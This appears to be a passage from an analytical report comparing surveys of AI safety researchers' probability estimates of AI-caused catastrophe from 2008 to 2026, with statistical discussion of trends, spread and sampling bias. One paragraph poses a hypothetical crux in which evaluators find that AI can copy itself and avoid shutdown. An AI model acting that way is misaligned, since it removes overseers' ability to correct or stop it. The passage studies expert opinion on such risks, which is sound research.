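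When experts don't change their answers, the reason is just as unclear. Karger and colleagues suspect that tournament participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme answers about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate does suggest a bias, but people who sincerely think the danger is decades away would also give extreme answers only about the distant future.

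People in the tournament who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. This suggests a difference in outlook, because a general belief that civilisation is fragile would produce that pattern and a dispute about AI alone would not. People with such different starting points could weigh every argument fairly and still disagree widely.

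Small changes of mind are also common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% described some change in beliefs, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Participants in some of those collaborations had new studies to learn from, whereas the forecasters had to rely mostly on arguments.

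Participants stated in advance how they would respond to each crux, which offers a way to tell stubbornness from a difference in outlook. If an evaluator finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, a sceptic who promised to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% should do so. If nobody has found this by 2030, the worried participants should lower their estimates. If participants keep these promises and still disagree, they have different outlooks. Anyone who finds reasons not to keep them is probably being stubborn.

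## Whether the surveys can be joined into a record over time

No published survey appears to have asked safety and governance researchers for their overall estimate of AI risk and later repeated the question with a comparable group. Tracking a long-run trend therefore means comparing surveys that different people designed for different purposes.

| Date | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Answers | Median | Spread |
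|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Participants in an Oxford conference on global catastrophes | Human extinction by superintelligent AI | 2100 | Not reported (possibly 13) | 5% | Shown only on a chart |
| August 2020 | Prominent safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently | None | 75 | 10% | From 0.1% to 100% |
| May 2021 | People working on long-term AI topics, mostly at six organisations | Drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | None | 44 | 30% | All answers public |
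| October to November 2022 | People who know about AI governance from a longtermist perspective | Existential catastrophe from AI | Not public | 107 | Not public | Not public |
| February 2026 | Guests of an invitation-only summit | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 59 | 25% | Middle half from 14% to 50% |

There is little reason to read the medians as a trend in opinion, because no two rows share the same population, event and deadline. The medians rise sixfold from 2008 to 2021 and then dip slightly by 2026, which would be an odd pattern given the very fast AI progress of those last five years. The 2022 row has no figures because Rethink Priorities still restricts how people may share its results.

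The 2008 row may rest on only 13 people. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no number of respondents, but Aird (2020, *Database of existential risk estimates*) notes that a later review gives that figure. If it is right, the median is the seventh-lowest answer, and a slightly different group of attendees could have changed it a lot. Aird nevertheless suspected that most of his readers had come across these estimates, and believed they had influenced his own choice of career.

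### The closest matches

The 2008 and 2026 surveys used the same deadline. The 2026 question covered extinction from any cause, so its 25% should be compared with the 2008 median of 19% for extinction from any cause, rather than with the 5%. The increase is then six percentage points instead of fivefold. Because the 2026 question also included permanent disempowerment, this increase is not evidence that anyone had become more worried.

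The August 2020 and February 2026 surveys are more interesting to compare, because the first group all worked in the field and most of the second did. The mean rose from 23% to 34%. But in the 2020 survey, Clarke and colleagues also asked about a catastrophe within 50 years, and the mean for that was 12%. Adding a deadline lowered the mean by 11 points, as much as the difference between the two surveys.

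If the deadline had been 2100, consistent respondents would have given a mean between 12% and 23%, so matching the deadlines would make the rise larger, at 11 to 22 points. Matching the events would probably make it smaller, because the summit's guests could count a nuclear war unrelated to AI, or a loss of human control that they didn't consider bad. (The 2020 definition was broader in one respect, since it included futures where humanity survives but falls far short of its potential because it uses AI poorly.) Nobody has measured either correction for 2026, so it is unclear whether the two together would make the rise larger or smaller.

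### Could the rise since 2020 be chance?

Sampling noise is easier to check. Suppose both groups were random samples of the field, everyone answered independently, and the answers in 2020 had the same standard deviation as those in 2026, about 24 points. The standard error of the difference between the means is then

24 × √(1/75 + 1/59) ≈ 4.2 points.

If the field's mean hadn't changed, a gap of more than about 8 points (1.96 × 4.2) would occur one time in twenty. If the assumptions hold, the actual gap of 11 points is probably not noise.

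Clarke and colleagues didn't publish a standard deviation for the overall risk, so the 24 points for 2020 is a guess, but their mean of 23% and median of 10% limit how large the standard deviation can be. It would be largest, at 39 points, if half the respondents said 0%, 30% said 10% and 20% said 100%. In that case, the threshold would rise from 8 points to just under 11, and the gap would become borderline.

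Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If both samples consisted of groups of five colleagues whose answers had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of each mean would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large. The threshold would then rise to 8.2 × √1.8 ≈ 11 points, even with the original standard deviation. Such clustering is realistic, given how far the MIRI staff's answers in Bensinger's survey were from everyone else's.

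The lower halves of the distributions provide better evidence that the groups differed, because a few extreme answers can't affect them much. At least half of the respondents in 2020 gave 10% or less, while only about a quarter in 2026 gave less than 14%. The share who gave 10% or less was therefore at least 25 percentage points lower in 2026, and the standard error of that difference is about 8 points. Even with the clustering in the example above, the difference would be more than two standard errors from zero.

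So the people who answered in 2026 probably did give higher figures for reasons other than luck. That still doesn't mean researchers changed their minds, because neither sample was random. For example, suppose a third of the respondents in 2020 gave answers averaging 2%, and people like them don't go to summits on existential security. Leaving them out would raise the mean of the others to

(23 − ⅓ × 2) / ⅔ ≈ 33.5%,

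which is almost the whole rise. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, so something like this could well have happened.

### Did the estimates come closer together?

Comparing the spread of answers across surveys requires more than medians, and few of the surveyors published enough data. Bensinger released all 44 anonymised answers, and the summit's organisers published the standard deviation, quartiles and range. Readers can compare the spread in those two surveys, but only one was specifically about AI systems failing to do what people intended. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted every answer as a dot, so readers could estimate the figures from the chart.

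Clarke and colleagues published detailed measures of spread from August 2020 only for the conditional probabilities of their scenarios. The range for the overall risk comes from *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* by Scott Alexander, who had seen the full paper. The mean and median again limit the possible standard deviation. The minimum is 13 points, with half the respondents at 10% and half at 36%, and the maximum is the 39 points above. Disagreement at the summit, where the standard deviation was 24 points, could therefore have been much lower or much higher than in 2020.

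Publishing the missing 2020 standard deviation would not reliably reveal a modest narrowing of disagreement. For bell-shaped data, the standard error of a standard deviation is roughly the standard deviation divided by √(2*n*), where *n* is the number of answers. That is 8% of the standard deviation with 75 answers and 9% with 59. A fall to 24 points would clearly exceed chance only if the 2020 figure were about 31 or more, so a drop of a fifth could go undetected. Risk estimates are also skewed, which makes their standard deviation less stable than this formula assumes.

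The range narrowed from 0.1–100% to 5–95%, but a range depends only on the lowest and highest answers, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to attend such a summit. Spread is easier to compare over time for AI experts in general, because AI Impacts publishes all its anonymised answers and anyone can apply the same measure of spread to them.

### New topics, or new boxes to tick

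The topics that surveyors offered are easier to compare across surveys than the probabilities, but the comparison is still loose. The table's entries for the summit are based partly on guests' comments.

| Topic | August 2020 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Three of the five named scenarios | One category |
| People using AI to seize permanent power | Part of "misuse" | Its own category |
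| AI-enabled bioterrorism | Part of "misuse" | Rated separately |
| Digital sentience | Not a named scenario | Rated separately |
| A pause or slowdown in AI development | Outside the survey's subject | No category, though one guest wanted it |

The 2022 survey falls between these two, but Rethink Priorities' public post describes its 53 goals without listing them.

Concern about human dictators is older than the table suggests, so the table does not show that the field started with misaligned AI and discovered this danger later. When the organisers of the 2008 poll invited participants to add risks of their own, several named a totalitarian world government. In 2021, Alexander's examples of misuse included billionaires who become "a permanent feudal oligarchy". By 2026 guests could rate this danger separately, but there is no earlier rating to compare it with, and the comments that respondents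 left under "other scenarios" in 2020 aren't public.

The number of answer options that cover a danger can also affect how important it looks. The median respondent in 2020 gave the three misaligned AI scenarios a combined probability of 50%, the same as an even split across the survey's six options. Most respondents didn't divide their probabilities evenly, but those who were unsure may have leaned that way. If a future survey listed misaligned AI as one option out of six, an even split would give it only 17%, and a reader comparing the two surveys could mistake the change in format for a large drop in concern.

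The kind of question changed too. The 2020 surveyors asked what would cause a catastrophe, while those in 2022 and 2026 asked where money or other resources should go. In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum asked 54 AI safety experts, 19 of whom answered, which talent and infrastructure the field lacked and how it should relate to effective altruism. Each set of questions suited the people who had to make decisions with the answers, so we learn at least as much from the sequence about surveyors' needs as about researchers' opinions.

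Some of the new topics probably reflect changes in researchers' views, since surveyors consult people in the field before they draft a questionnaire. To find out how much, surveyors could begin with an open question, as O'Donovan and colleagues did with AI researchers, and show the list of options only afterwards. They could also test an old question against its replacement. Giving each version to half the respondents would work poorly at a meeting of 59 people, because the two halves would have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to exceed chance. Asking everyone both questions would be more precise, although people may adjust their second answer to fit the first.

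### Public lists of estimates

Aird started his database in 2020 because he thought people concerned about existential risk relied too heavily on a few numbers, especially those from 2008. He collected every quantitative estimate he could find and let readers suggest more. A commenter wanted forecasters to use more consistent questions. Aird agreed, but thought the first problem to fix was that it is often unclear what is being estimated.

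The spreadsheet is useful for finding sources, but it isn't a time series. Entries in the same category can differ in their deadlines, and some cover only extinction while others cover any existential catastrophe. Aird also warns that many of the people in it had probably seen each other's estimates. A number can therefore stay stable for years simply because people keep repeating it. The spreadsheet was last updated in May 2023. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, an unfinished page, draws heavily on it, so agreement between the two lists isn't independent confirmation.

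An older catalogue, Rowe and Beard's *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), lists four estimates for AI that are not all independent. The first is the 5% from the 2008 poll. The third, a range of 0–10% from a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong, includes that poll among its sources, so an average of the four would partly count the same answers twice.

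The second entry is a mean of 18% from a survey of AI experts that Müller and Bostrom published in 2014. Rowe and Beard summarise it as the probability that human-level machine intelligence would lead to extinction, but respondents estimated the chance of an outcome labelled "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", assuming that such machines would exist. Copying the 18% into a table of overall extinction risk would omit that assumption and replace existential catastrophe with extinction.

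Some published probabilities aren't forecasts. According to Rowe and Beard, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change used a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the century because he needed a figure for calculating how much weight to give future generations, and he chose one that his audience wouldn't find too low. *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, a short slide deck, lists similar problems with pooling such numbers, including estimates that cover different events and time horizons, and collections that nobody keeps up to date.

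Estimates published under people's names may also differ systematically from those in anonymous surveys. Bensinger's 2021 results were about the fourth highest of some fifteen estimates in Aird's database. He suspected that people with high estimates were reluctant to publish them under their own names, for fear of sounding like cranks or causing panic. Reluctance may explain part of the difference but not all of it, because the anonymous surveys of 2008 and August 2020 also produced lower figures than his.

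### The same people, asked again

A few individuals have published estimates more than once. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports that their P(doom), informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. Tracking one person avoids the problem of changing membership. But writers whose estimates haven't moved have less reason to publish again, so a collection of such posts would exaggerate how much people change their minds.

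The rise suggests that the February 2026 row could already be out of date. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the evidence behind such estimates changed dramatically over the previous year, as AI systems became far more autonomous, better at hacking and more useful for AI research. It quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, as expecting humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". His statement doesn't belong in the table because he didn't say how likely humanity was to build it that way.

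One group, the worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration (some of them safety researchers), gave estimates on the same question twice, but only eight weeks apart. Four organisations received both Clarke and colleagues' August 2020 survey and Bensinger's: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy. The questions differed, however, and Clarke and colleagues published no results by employer.

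Bensinger's survey would be the easiest to repeat. It had only two main questions, and he published their exact wording and every answer, along with respondents' employers where they gave them. If someone sent the same questions to the same organisations again, they could compare the typical estimate and the spread with those from 2021, and check whether any difference came from a change in who answered. With 44 answers in each round and a standard deviation of about 30 points, the mean would have to move by about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance.
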